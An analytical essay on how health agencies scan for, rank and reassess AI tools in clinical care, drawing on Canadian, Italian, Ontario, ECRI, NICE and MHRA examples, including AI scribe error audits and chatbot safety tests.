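The advisers recommended early on that the agency list categories of technology, because individual products change too fast. This is sensible, but it did not keep the list current. The agency admits that a new category, AI agents, emerged while the project was under way and that the workshop participants had not considered it. (An agent is a program that plans its own work and carries out tasks for a user.)

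The agency replied that agents were starting to appear in several of the listed categories and that the same five issues applied to them. That is partly right, but the entry on notetaking assumes that a clinician reads, edits and signs a draft, and an agent that then orders a blood test doesn't fit that description. Participants can choose only from the items they are given. Four months passed between the workshop and publication, and the agency could have reconvened the group for an hour in that time.

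Some of the categories are also very broad. Canada's Drug Agency uses "disease treatment" to cover both Wysa, a mental health chatbot for patients, and LOWE, a program that helps researchers discover drugs. The agency lists OpenEvidence under training and education, although it notes the tool was designed for use at the point of care. A manager looking for tools that influence treatment decisions would probably not look under education.

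Categories are least useful to a hospital that has to judge one product. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, a set of vendor profiles from the province's purchasing agency, includes Heidi, a scribe that also brings up clinical guidelines during the consultation. This feature is clinical decision support, which a hospital that approved "notetaking" might not realise it had bought. The Watch List entry rightly recommends that clinicians check the notes, but it cannot show which scribe makes the fewest mistakes.

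Canada's Drug Agency does assess single products, but more slowly. It reviewed RapidAI, software that looks for blocked large arteries and bleeding on brain scans of people with suspected strokes. The agency consulted an expert panel, involved a patient and applied a British checklist for digital technologies. Even so, it judged only the modules that detect these two problems, not other features such as processing blood-flow scans. Young, Lachance and colleagues, in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Health Technologies*, describe this review as part of the agency's initial experience with such products.

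The annual list has since moved to regenerative medicine. For Canada's Drug Agency's *2026 Watch List* (2026), 20 participants chose from 25 items by the same method. The agency also follows AI through scans of single topics, such as Canada's Drug Agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Patient Flow* and others on AI-assisted brain-wave monitoring for hidden seizures and decision support for end-of-life conversations. In a scan of chatbots published before the 2025 list, Clark argued for examining such products closely before they become part of standard care. The agency's guidance on AI, reported by Becaris Publishing, concerns AI that extracts data for evidence submissions and has little to do with tools used on patients. The scans are useful, but they don't update the 2025 list as a whole.

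### Scoring instead of discussing

A workshop's reasoning can be hard to reconstruct. An alternative is multi-criteria decision analysis, in which a panel scores each option on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. *Multi–Criteria–Decision–Analysis (MCDA) for the Horizon Scanning of Health Innovations* (Ruggeri, Cadeddu and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that Italy's national health institute built during the COVID-19 pandemic. Six staff members scored each technology from 1 to 7, separately for value and risk, on the usual subjects of a health technology assessment, such as effectiveness, safety, cost and ethics. The weights depended on whose perspective the panel wanted to represent.

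Here is the score for one example, a contact-tracing app, with the weights for patients and citizens. Dividing the published figures by the weights gives the raw scores, which can exceed 7 because each criterion combines several subjects.

| Criterion | Weight | Value | Weighted value | Risk | Weighted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 15% | 10 | 1.50 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Clinical | 45% | 9 | 4.05 | 6 | 2.70 |
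| Ethical | 40% | 3 | 1.20 | 4 | 1.60 |
| Total | | | 6.75 | | 5.05 |

The decision-makers' weights are 35%, 35% and 30%. With these, the same raw scores give a value of 7.55, because the app did well on economics and badly on ethics. The two totals place a technology in one of four zones. The app landed in the "comfort zone" of low risk and high value, and the team recommended a full HTA and a pilot. Technologies with high risk and high value also get a full HTA. Those with low risk and low value are not a priority. The team rejects anything with high risk and low value, as it did the other example, a transparent protective device with temperature and sweat sensors.

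The app's rating is less certain than it looks. Ruggeri and colleagues varied the weights in 1,000 simulations, and the app stayed in the comfort zone in at least 90% of them from every perspective. But they did not vary the scores, which came from the same six people. No patients or citizens took part, and the weights representing their perspective came from the literature. The team acknowledges that it did not select its panel systematically and that the borders between the zones, set at 3.5 on each axis, were arbitrary. A border of 3.5 would make the app high-risk if applied directly to the totals above, so the team presumably rescaled the totals before plotting them.

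Still, the method has two advantages over the Canadian workshop. Anyone who disagrees can point to the number they dispute. More importantly, it scores risk separately, so a technology's benefits cannot obscure its dangers. Its weakness for horizon scanning is that it rejects dangerous, low-value products. That makes sense for a ministry deciding what to fund, but if hospitals can buy such a product without the ministry's help, a scanning agency ought to put it near the top of its alerts.

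### Whether the criteria favour promise

Agencies usually rank technologies by some mix of novelty, need, impact and cost. In principle these criteria are neutral between benefit and harm, since a harmful technology can also have a large impact. But the Canadian criteria mention safety only once, as an example of a patient outcome alongside clinical benefit and quality of life. The agency also describes the list as showing what is needed to "optimize the proliferation of these technologies", which is an odd aim for an early warning system.

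AI notetaking is a good test of choosing by consensus. Participants suggested that it might be a safer early use of AI than diagnosis or treatment. They had evidence of benefit from family doctors in Ontario, who reported that AI scribes saved them about three hours a week on administration, and from a ten-week pilot in which doctors spent less time on documentation during appointments. The agency also recorded that scribes can invent events, leave out important information, struggle with some languages and describe physical examinations inaccurately.

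A year later, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) showed how common these faults were. Supply Ontario had given competing vendors the same two simulated consultations, and medical evaluators had checked the resulting notes. All 20 of the vendors it approved had produced errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Two recordings are a small sample, and they don't show that any patient came to harm. But the vendors produced the notes offline and could have run each recording several times, so the results may overstate the tools' accuracy.

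Supply Ontario scored vendors with a weighted sum of 530 points, of which accuracy was worth 20 and the vendor's presence in Ontario 159. A vendor needed 371 points and had no minimum to reach on any single criterion. It could therefore have scored zero on accuracy, security and bias and still reached 371, because the other criteria were worth up to 407 points. Although this was a purchasing exercise, not a horizon scan, it shows how a single total can let other strengths make up for serious risks. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected a call for heavier weights, saying its mandatory requirements already cover these matters.

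The participants were probably right about the comparison they made. A doctor who was in the room can spot a wrong drug in a note, but nobody checks the images that an autonomous X-ray tool reports as normal. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, responded to the audit by arguing that the inaccuracies are a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. However, the auditor had found poor discipline among the buyers, and the approved systems were not required to make doctors confirm that they had read the note.

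The comparison also leaves out scale. Canada Health Infoway, which runs a national scribe programme, reported that an independent evaluation covering 12,019 primary care clinicians found meaningful benefits. If each of them recorded 20 consultations a day, and one note in a thousand contained a serious error that the clinician missed, there would be about 240 such notes a day. A tool that is fairly safe per use can therefore do more harm than a riskier one used in only three hospitals. Ease of adoption counted in favour of notetaking at the workshop, but it also means that even a small error rate can affect many patients.

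The best reply is that the five issues are meant to cover the risks, so it is unfair to judge the technologies column alone. The issues covered much of what the auditor later found. Canada's Drug Agency warned that it was unclear whether scribes complied with privacy law, and the auditor found that 11 of Ontario's 20 approved vendors had not submitted an outside security audit or certification. The agency also warned about bias, and Ontario had asked vendors to describe their controls for it without requiring test results. A hospital that worked through the issues before buying a scribe would have asked better questions than the province did.

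The issues apply to all five technologies alike, though, and the most obvious danger of a scribe, that the note is wrong and nobody notices, is split among the notetaking entry, the liability issue and a discarded item in an appendix. The five issues include environmental costs but not overreliance. Energy use is a fair concern for a health system, but it won't help a hospital decide which tool to keep away from patients. The agency could fix this without changing its method by asking the same participants to vote again, this time on which technologies would do the most harm if they spread unchecked. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, already publishes a yearly list of hazards.

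## The case for tracking hazards and actual use

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports that by February 2024 a fifth of British GPs surveyed had used it or a similar tool in their clinical work. Their employers did not have to buy anything, and no regulator had reviewed ChatGPT as a medical device. A scan of trials, patents or device files would have found little.

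People who want scanners to track hazards and actual use argue that a scanning unit that starts from developers will often hear of a tool too late. They say the unit should also ask staff and patients what they use and collect reports of what goes wrong.

### What staff and patients already use

Blease's team repeated the survey in January 2025 with the same questions and a new sample of 1,005 GPs from Doctors.net.uk, an online network for doctors. A quarter of them (249) now used generative AI in practice. Of those users, 176 used ChatGPT and 44 used the scribe Heidi. Paperwork was the most common task, but 67 GPs had asked the tools for possible diagnoses and 61 for treatment options, about 7% and 6% of all respondents.

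Of all respondents, 85% said their employer had not encouraged such tools, 3% said it had banned them, and 95% said it had given them no training. The 35 GPs whose employers had banned the tools were more likely to use them than those whose employers had not. That group is small, and some employers may have banned the tools after GPs had started using them, but a horizon scanner clearly can't rely on an employer's policy to find out whether its staff use the tools.

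This kind of scanning takes little time and effort. The questions took three to five minutes to answer, went out with a regular monthly questionnaire and received a thousand responses within 20 days. The journal article appeared ten months later, but a scanning unit that commissioned the questions itself could have had the results by February.

The sample is the weak point because the GPs volunteered through a website, and doctors who spend time online may be keener on chatbots. Still, a larger survey from the same year gave a similar figure. The Royal College of General Practitioners surveyed 2,108 GPs for *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*. According to Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, 28% of the 597 who listed their tasks used AI to support clinical decisions. That is about 8% of the whole sample.

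American hospital staff seem to use different tools. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, surveyed all 70 clinicians who care for inpatients on the general medical service of one large teaching hospital. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool, yet 36 of the 54 who replied used one. Of these, 28 chose OpenEvidence, a chatbot for medical professionals that draws on journals and guidelines, and only four chose ChatGPT. Respondents could pick just one platform, so the survey did not count anyone who used ChatGPT as a second choice.

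Estimates of use also depend on how the question is worded. In December 2025 Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 health professionals and administrators about unauthorised AI. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 40% had come across such tools at work and 17% had used one. One in ten had used one for direct patient care. The 17% is far below the two-thirds in Bagla's hospital, perhaps because doctors don't think of a free website as "unauthorised", or don't like to admit using one. Wolters Kluwer also sells AI tools for health care, so it has a commercial interest in hospitals worrying about tools they have not approved.

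*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) describes unofficial use of ChatGPT that the researchers discovered by accident. In the winter of 2023–24, they asked 357 Swedish doctors who already used AI how it had changed their work. While sorting the answers, they noticed that doctors were using ChatGPT through personal accounts and on private devices. Doctors used it for second opinions, rare cases and messages to patients, often because the hospital's own systems did not meet the need. The study can't show how common this was because only AI users took part. But the doctors' reasons suggest that horizon scanners can look for the next unofficial tool where staff complain most about the official ones.

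Some patients use AI instead of the health system. In March 2026, King's College London surveyed 2,093 UK adults and found that one in seven use chatbots instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and one in ten had used AI instead of seeing a trained mental health professional (*One in seven use chatbots instead of contacting GP*).

### How ECRI builds its list

ECRI, the American patient safety organisation, has published its Top 10 Health Technology Hazards list since 2008. It defines a hazard as a fault, a design feature or a "method of use" that might put patients or users at risk. Because the definition includes how people use a product, the list can cover products that nobody sells for medical purposes.

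ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) describes how ECRI compiles the list. Staff engineers, scientists, clinicians and safety analysts nominate topics, drawing on incident investigations, ECRI's own laboratory tests, hospital visits, published research, and conversations with clinicians, purchasing staff and suppliers. They also consider thousands of problem reports, some sent directly to ECRI and others shared by hospitals with its patient safety arm. Specialists from across the organisation and outside advisers then choose ten topics.

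They weigh six things:

- how likely the hazard is to kill or seriously injure someone
- how often it occurs
- how many places or people it could affect
- how hard it is to notice before errors multiply
- how much publicity it is likely to attract
- whether anyone can do something practical about it now

Every hazard on ECRI's list must be preventable to some degree, and a strong case on any one of the other five criteria can then be enough to include it. The ranking is therefore a judgement about what needs attention, and ECRI says the top items aren't necessarily the most frequent or the most severe.

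The fourth criterion, which ECRI calls insidiousness, suits AI well because a fluent wrong answer looks just like a correct one. Neither the Canadian workshop nor the Italian scoring system had a similar criterion. Publicity is a more doubtful criterion because it raises the ranking of hazards that journalists have already noticed, and by then many patients may have been exposed to them.

ECRI's list covers generic hazards but not problems with particular models or suppliers, and only members get its detailed recommendations. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would get little help from the public version.

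### AI's place on the list

ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* gives the history:

| Year of list | Rank | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | AI for diagnostic imaging may misrepresent some patient groups |
| 2022 | 7 | AI that reconstructs scans can distort the image |
| 2023 | – | No AI entry |
| 2024 | 5 | Insufficient governance of AI in medical technologies |
| 2025 | 1 | Risks with AI-enabled health technologies |
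| 2026 | 1 | Misuse of AI chatbots in health care |

The first two entries describe specific technical faults that a radiology department could check for. The 2024 entry is about hospitals' poor oversight of their AI, and the 2025 entry covers almost all AI. ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* makes one valuable point, that AI outside device regulation, such as some scheduling and documentation software, can still profoundly affect care. But a warning about AI in general doesn't help a manager decide which purchase to stop.

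The entry in ECRI's 2026 list is narrower and more useful, but it appeared in January 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The 2025 list was out by early December 2024. As of 5 December 2026, ECRI had not published a 2027 list.

### The chatbot tests

Chatbots topped ECRI's 2026 list of health technology hazards partly because ECRI tested them. *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, summarises ECRI's webinar on the list. ECRI tested only widely available chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which both patients and professionals use. It deliberately left out products designed for health, including ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence. That fits the hazard ECRI had in mind, people relying on tools that nobody built or checked for medical use.

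ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that chatbots suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests, promoted poor-quality supplies and invented body parts. The most detailed example concerns electrosurgery, in which a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current. A large pad on the patient's skin, the return electrode, carries the current away. It needs good contact over muscle, because over bone the current can concentrate in a small patch of skin and burn it. ECRI asked whether the pad could go over the shoulder blade, and one unnamed chatbot said it could.

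A theatre nurse might type this sort of question instead of looking for the manual, and most people would not think of it as medical advice. A scanning unit that looked only for AI giving diagnoses would miss it.

ECRI's public account does not include the number of questions, the model versions or an error rate. Experts who know where the dangers lie can find failures quickly, but one wrong answer shows only that a failure can happen, not how often. If a tester asks 20 questions and gets one dangerous answer, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. That interval also assumes the questions are a fair sample of what people ask, and testers who are looking for faults choose difficult ones.

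A test that found no errors would be just as hard to interpret. A tester would need to ask about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in a thousand answers. More than 40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health information every day, according to an OpenAI analysis cited by ECRI. If each asked one question, an error that rare would reach about 40,000 people a day.

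Testing chatbots with expert questions also shows little about how people use them or act on their answers. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, or may ignore the chatbot and ring the surgery. A nurse may still check the manual. To learn how much harm chatbots do, researchers would need questions from real patients, clinicians to grade the answers without knowing where they came from, and some record of what the patients did.

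I think ECRI's tests give a hospital good reason to tell staff to check a chatbot's answers against a reliable source, but no basis for choosing which chatbot to ban.

 

ECRI's tests are relevant to the British GPs, among whom ChatGPT dominated, but they left out OpenEvidence, which most of the AI users in Bagla's hospital chose. A tool that searches medical journals may well be safer, but ECRI's tests offer no evidence either way.

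### Who reports an AI error

Incident reports should show what goes wrong in ordinary use, which a handful of test questions can't do. In the United States, the FDA collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that reporting is mandatory for manufacturers and voluntary for clinicians, patients and carers.

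Finding the AI cases in such a database is laborious. The standard naming system for devices has no codes for AI, and the international list of device problems that regulators share puts all software, including AI, in one of its 27 top-level categories, A11. A program that crashes and one that misses a tumour could therefore both be coded A11.

Researchers get around this by searching for known products. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* searched MAUDE for the names of manufacturers and their devices. This method finds only AI devices that the researchers already know about, and it doesn't work for general chatbots, which regulators do not treat as devices. *Current challenges* also tried language-processing software on the reports, found it too inaccurate, and screened reports by hand.

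*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 MAUDE reports linked to AI devices and found extensive gaps in four important fields. These gaps are separate from the problem of unreported events.

Nobody knows how many events go unreported. ECRI called for more data in August 2026, pointing out that no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. It had surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

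The survey is too small to yield a national rate, but the 35% is striking because the respondents' job is to know about errors. Schluth, who works on device safety at ECRI, suggests one reason may be that users don't recognise when a product contains AI. Errors involving general chatbots are probably even less likely to be reported. A doctor who used one against the rules has a motive to keep quiet, and a patient who followed bad advice at home may never tell anyone.

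ECRI has tried to close part of this gap. Its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service started in 1972, now has an explicit route for reporting AI errors, including those caught in time. Staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. The first reports had arrived by November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), though ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, did not say how many.

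In December ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. The contract concerns medical devices, so it presumably won't cover general chatbots, which top ECRI's own list of hazards.

### Warnings that come after exposure

The main objection to this approach is that it starts too late. A hazard list built from incident reports warns people about something that is already happening to patients. ECRI ranked chatbots first almost two years after a fifth of the GPs in Blease's first survey said they used them.

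Defenders can reply that hospitals don't all adopt a tool at once, so early adopters' problems can warn the rest. Bagla's hospital had no system-wide AI in August 2025, so the January 2026 list may well have come before its first big purchase. Surgeons used the bone cement Boneloc on 15 patients in Sweden and 1,800 in Britain, a difference that suggests how many people a timely warning might spare.

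Buyers can also use experience elsewhere to ask better questions. Schabacker advises them to ask whether a device solves a problem that staff have, whose data the developer used, who else uses the device and who has the authority to switch it off. He also doubts that a nominal human check offers much protection. Requiring a clinician to glance at each X-ray the AI has read doesn't show how often clinicians catch the AI's serious mistakes.

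This reply is convincing for AI scribes and imaging software, which somebody has to buy. It fails for free chatbots, because a warning can't come before a purchase that never happens. It can only change the habits of people who already use them.

Surveys of use can give earlier warning than hazard lists. Blease's team cites a survey from October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, in which 44% of 138 American psychiatrists had used its 3.5 model to help with clinical questions. A scanning unit that routinely asked doctors such questions could have alerted hospitals more than two years before chatbots topped ECRI's hazard list, although it would have known only about the use and not yet about the harm.

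## The case for reassessing tools after they enter care

A test result or hazard warning applies to the version of a tool that was examined, and AI companies replace versions quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). At that pace Google would release about 30 models between annual watch lists. The supplier of a clinical tool built on a Google model does not have to adopt each new one, but it can switch models remotely and keep the product's name.

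People who favour reassessment therefore want agencies to put more of their effort into detecting changes and reassessing tools. Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment*, make this case to NICE, England's HTA agency, which paid for the work but need not adopt it. They reviewed 37 documents, including 17 guidance or policy papers and 18 peer-reviewed studies or reviews. Research on outcomes was scarce, so their case rests more on reasoning about how the tools work than on documented harm.

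### A service that keeps changing

For health technology assessment, Hill and colleagues define "frontier AI" as tools whose effects, costs and risks depend heavily on how a hospital sets them up and oversees them, and which can change in important ways once in use. They describe such a tool as an evolving service. The term usually refers to the most capable models, but their definition doesn't depend on model size.

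Their main example is a copilot inside a patient record system, such as the tools the record supplier Epic has built on large language models. The copilot summarises a patient's history, drafts notes and prepares follow-up actions. Its behaviour depends on which records it can search, what instructions shape its output, and whether a clinician must approve each draft. One hospital might only let it draft notes for a doctor to edit and sign. Another might let the same product fill in coded fields, suggest follow-up and start the next step unless somebody stops it. The second hospital would learn very little about its own risks from a trial in the first.

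Their counterexample is a chest X-ray triage tool that runs on the hospital's own computers and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether an image suggests a collapsed lung. The manufacturer makes rare, controlled updates, and the tool affects a single step in a patient's care. Evidence about it should stay valid for longer and apply better to other hospitals, so NICE's usual methods will do.

The distinction concerns how long evidence lasts, not how dangerous a tool is. The start-up's autonomous software, which reports normal X-rays without a radiologist looking, could count as a fixed product if the company locked its model, but it might still be far riskier than a copilot that drafts letters. A fixed model's performance can also change. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which describes tests that the UK's device regulator ran with companies, includes a tool called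 Octopath that looks for cancer on tissue slides. Its sensitivity (the share of true cases it found) was about 91% but varied notably from week to week, apparently because the patients changed.

### How evidence decays

Hill and colleagues use the term "evidence decay" for the way good evidence loses its relevance over time. All medical evidence ages to some extent. A drug trial becomes less relevant once the standard treatment improves or doctors start giving the drug to other kinds of patient, even though the drug itself stays the same. With a copilot, the supplier may also change the model, the documents it draws on, its instructions, its safety filters or the way it presents results. Any of these changes can be made without a new version number, and the hospital can make some of them itself.

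Suppose NICE recommends a copilot that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a GP what happened in hospital. In this invented example, 20 of every 1,000 drafts in the trial left out something serious, such as a decision to stop a medicine. Doctors caught 15 of these before signing, so five faulty letters per 1,000 reached GPs. A year later the supplier replaces the underlying model with a better one, and only 15 drafts per 1,000 have a serious omission. But the new drafts read more smoothly and the doctors have come to trust the copilot, so they catch only five. Ten faulty letters per 1,000 now reach GPs, twice as many as before, even though fewer drafts have serious omissions.

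After the switch, the trial still shows how long doctors took to write these letters unaided, but it no longer shows how often the tool's letters are wrong, what kinds of mistake they contain or how long they take to check.

Retesting only the model would be misleading here, because it would show an improvement on the old test records. Reviewers would have to compare signed letters with the patients' records. To detect a rise from five to ten faulty letters per 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, they would need about 4,700 letters from each version. At five minutes a letter, checking the new version's letters alone would take about 390 hours. No hospital is going to do that for every update, so somebody has to decide which updates to check this way.

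### What NICE could require

NICE's guidance on new technologies often gave a date for review, but Hill and colleagues report that the reviews seldom took place. Staff had other priorities, and they often couldn't tell whether there was important new evidence until they had done much of the analysis.

The team therefore wants changes in the tool, and signs of trouble in use, to prompt a review. It makes 12 recommendations and grades each by how easily NICE could adopt it. Seven of them bear on tools that change:

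| Recommendation | What it would mean for the copilot | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the system in use | List the model, instructions, record access, safety filters, users and points where a human checks | Lower, longer term |
| Tie guidance to a version, configuration and use, with review triggers | Recommend it only as tested, and say which changes reopen the question | Moderate |
| Require a plan for managing changes | The supplier says which updates it expects, how it will test them and whom it will tell | Lower, longer term |
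| Plan how to gather evidence from NHS use | Decide beforehand which outcomes to follow and when to look at them | Moderate |
| Recommend conditionally, with rules for stopping | Allow limited use while monitoring continues | Moderate |
| Assess clinicians and AI together | Count the errors that remain after doctors have checked | High |
| Include running costs | Add monitoring, retesting and staff training to the licence fee | High |

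The grades are the team's opinion, and they point to a problem with the order of work. NICE can't tie its guidance to a configuration until someone has described it, but the team rates describing it as the harder step. Suppliers don't publish the details in any standard form. In the Innovation Observatory's scans, which Hill and colleagues draw on, the model behind many generative AI products was not even named. A scanning unit that listed such a product could not tell if the supplier later replaced the model.

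The triggers need more work too. The paper suggests a short list of changes that should always prompt a review: new claims, a different patient group or setting, a bigger role or more autonomy, major new connections to other software, and altered safety measures. Replacing the copilot's model is not on that list, so only later signs of harm would prompt a review. Elsewhere the paper gives updates to the model, instructions and data sources as possible triggers. Those would catch the replacement, but a copilot updated monthly could then be under review all the time.

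Hill and colleagues acknowledge that setting the threshold for reassessment is hard, and cite research on the incentives involved. Rules that are too strict may lead suppliers to update tools quietly to avoid a review, while lax rules would let through changes that alter a tool's value or safety. The threshold probably has to depend on what the tool is allowed to do. A new model in a copilot that only drafts letters might need just a quick test, but the same change in one that books appointments by itself might justify a full review.

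NICE would also depend on others to report changes. The supplier knows when it replaces the model, but may not know that a hospital has given the copilot access to more records. Hill and colleagues suggest that contracts should assign responsibility for tracking versions and asking for a review. This seems sensible, and hospitals could start without waiting for NICE.

Tools that staff adopt on their own are harder to reassess, because there may be no contract and no first assessment to update. Under one proposal, NICE could still recommend such a tool on condition that services first approve its uses, train staff and audit the results. For a GP who already uses ChatGPT, the useful comparison may then be between supervised and unsupervised use.

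### Agreeing changes in advance

Device regulators have been working on the same problem, and their main idea is the predetermined change control plan. Once the regulator or its delegate approves a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it, within set limits, without a full new assessment.

According to Hill and colleagues' summary of the FDA's guidance, American developers must describe the types of change they expect, how they will check them, which standards the tool must still meet and how they will assess the effects on safety and performance. In October 2023 the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published five shared principles for these plans. A plan should cover specific changes, match its controls to the risk, rest on evidence, keep users informed and account for the product's whole life.

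Britain is still writing the idea into law as part of a wider reform of device regulation. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, explains that an approved body, one of the organisations that certify devices, would have to approve each plan. The plans would not be available for Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, because approved bodies don't oversee those devices. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, reported a proposal to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027.

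It is unclear whether such a plan could cover the copilot's new model. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, experts who met in February 2026 thought that refinements to a tool's instructions might fit within a plan, but that moving to another version of the underlying model mostly would not. However, the draft plan for one product they discussed, an NHS tool that summarises patient records, does include model changes. Its developers treat a switch as major or minor depending on whether the new model belongs to the same family as the old one and reasons in the same way. The change goes ahead only if the tool passes set checks on matters such as invented content and completeness.

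The NHS developers' approach looks more workable. If every new model needed a full reassessment, suppliers would have good reason to stay on an old one, even when the new one was safer. But the checks have to include what doctors do with the output. Without that, the plan would have approved the switch in the invented example. The delegates also worried that small changes, each harmless alone, could together produce a different product. They wanted plans to track the cumulative effect and set a threshold for reassessment.

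A regulator's approval would not settle NICE's question. An update could leave a copilot as safe as before but make its drafts longer, so that doctors no longer save time. Hill and colleagues want NICE to use these plans to see which changes are coming and decide which should lead it to reopen its guidance. They don't propose that NICE approve the plans.

### Conditional use while evidence comes in

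NICE already gives provisional answers on digital products, devices and diagnostics that look promising but have little evidence behind them. Its early value assessment, launched in June 2022, aims to give patients quicker access while researchers gather the missing evidence.

Yee, Tappenden and Wailoo (2023), in *Economic Evaluation in NICE Early Value Assessments*, report that outside assessors had nine weeks to review the evidence and do any economic analysis for an early value assessment, compared with about 24 weeks for an ordinary assessment of a diagnostic. By September 2023 NICE had completed seven pilots and had ten more under way. Assessment reports were public for eleven of the 17, and seven of those reports contained no full economic model because the assessors lacked data on how well the technology worked or what it cost, or couldn't tell where it would fit into patients' care.

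At this stage, NICE refuses some AI tools and approves others. In September 2023 it concluded that software for finding signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays ordered by GPs needed more research before the NHS could use it. In January 2025 it allowed urgent care services to use four products that help staff spot fractures on X-rays while the NHS gathered more evidence. But these tools resemble the fixed X-ray example more than the copilot, so we can learn little from them about how the process would handle a product that changes halfway through the evidence gathering.

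Faster reviews alone won't solve that problem, because Google released its four models in less time than NICE's assessors have for one early review. Hill and colleagues propose extending conditional use to frontier AI, with added version control, closer monitoring and more frequent reassessment. They warn that the paperwork could become disproportionate, which is a danger for a programme meant to be quick.

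### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and the regulator test products together to find out where the rules don't work. Taking part doesn't bring approval, and the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) says the Airlock "is not a route to market". Forty companies applied for the pilot, which ended in March 2025, and four completed it. Another seven products went through the second phase over the following year.

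The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers SmartGuideline, a tool that answers medical questions by first looking up relevant passages in NICE's guidelines. In a test of 436 questions, it produced no fabrications, while a baseline model without the lookup produced 23. The tool's true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, and the result holds only for the model the company tested. Still, a fixed set of questions is easy to rerun, so it would suit a change control plan.

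Another pilot company, Newton's Tree, used a live dashboard covering 180 reports to monitor an AI tool at two hospitals. It found a pattern of clinicians at one hospital relying too much on the AI. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and differences in experience all contributed. The same software was therefore riskier at that hospital, and an accuracy test would not have shown why.

The second phase included TORTUS, an AI scribe, which the company tested in simulations and in a trial run under real conditions. Without active safeguards, about 39% of real notes showed signs of content beyond the scribe's intended purpose, which can mean moving from recording a consultation towards offering a diagnosis. With safeguards on, 20% did. One safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. Another, which stops users from manipulating the scribe through their prompts, did well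 in simulation but made no significant difference in practice, because real clinicians weren't trying to manipulate it. The fall to 20% presumably came mostly from the safeguard against invented content.

This is good evidence for monitoring tools after launch. A regulator who had seen only the simulations would have overestimated the scribe's protection, which made little difference in ordinary use. The result is also awkward for anyone who decides what to regulate by intended purpose, since one note in five still showed signs of going beyond that purpose.

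The MHRA also found that human checking can weaken as a tool improves. TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision, and workshop delegates thought that users who rarely see a mistake will look less carefully. They suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each output and how much they edit. Both measures take far less work to collect than 390 hours of expert review, but neither is conclusive. Doctors might edit less because they have stopped reading, or because the drafts have improved.

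Monitoring works best for common tasks. Eye2Gene, another product in the second phase, helps to identify inherited eye diseases, and any one clinic sees few patients with them. Genetic tests that would confirm its answers can take a long time or prove inconclusive. Its makers could collect data for years without knowing whether an update had made it worse, so developers of tools for rare diseases have to rely more on tests before launch.

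Eleven products from companies that chose to take part can't show how common these problems are. The case studies also report the companies' own tests, although the MHRA and outside experts discussed them. The case studies still influenced policy. In October 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in health care, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). They include continuous monitoring after deployment, according to pharmaphorum's *UK backs all health AI proposals in commission report* (2026). The Airlock's third phase will also focus on monitoring after deployment.

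### Taking a tool out again

Monitoring protects patients only if somebody can act on the results, and by then a hospital may find it very hard to do without the tool. The experts at the MHRA workshop thought that returning to work without AI might be unrealistic in some services, because staffing and routines adapt to it. After two years with the copilot, a hospital may have fewer medical secretaries, more patients per doctor and junior doctors who have rarely written a discharge summary from scratch. Switching the copilot off could then cause more faulty letters than leaving it on. On this view, strict assessment should come before adoption, because a promise to reassess later mostly makes it easier to approve a tool.

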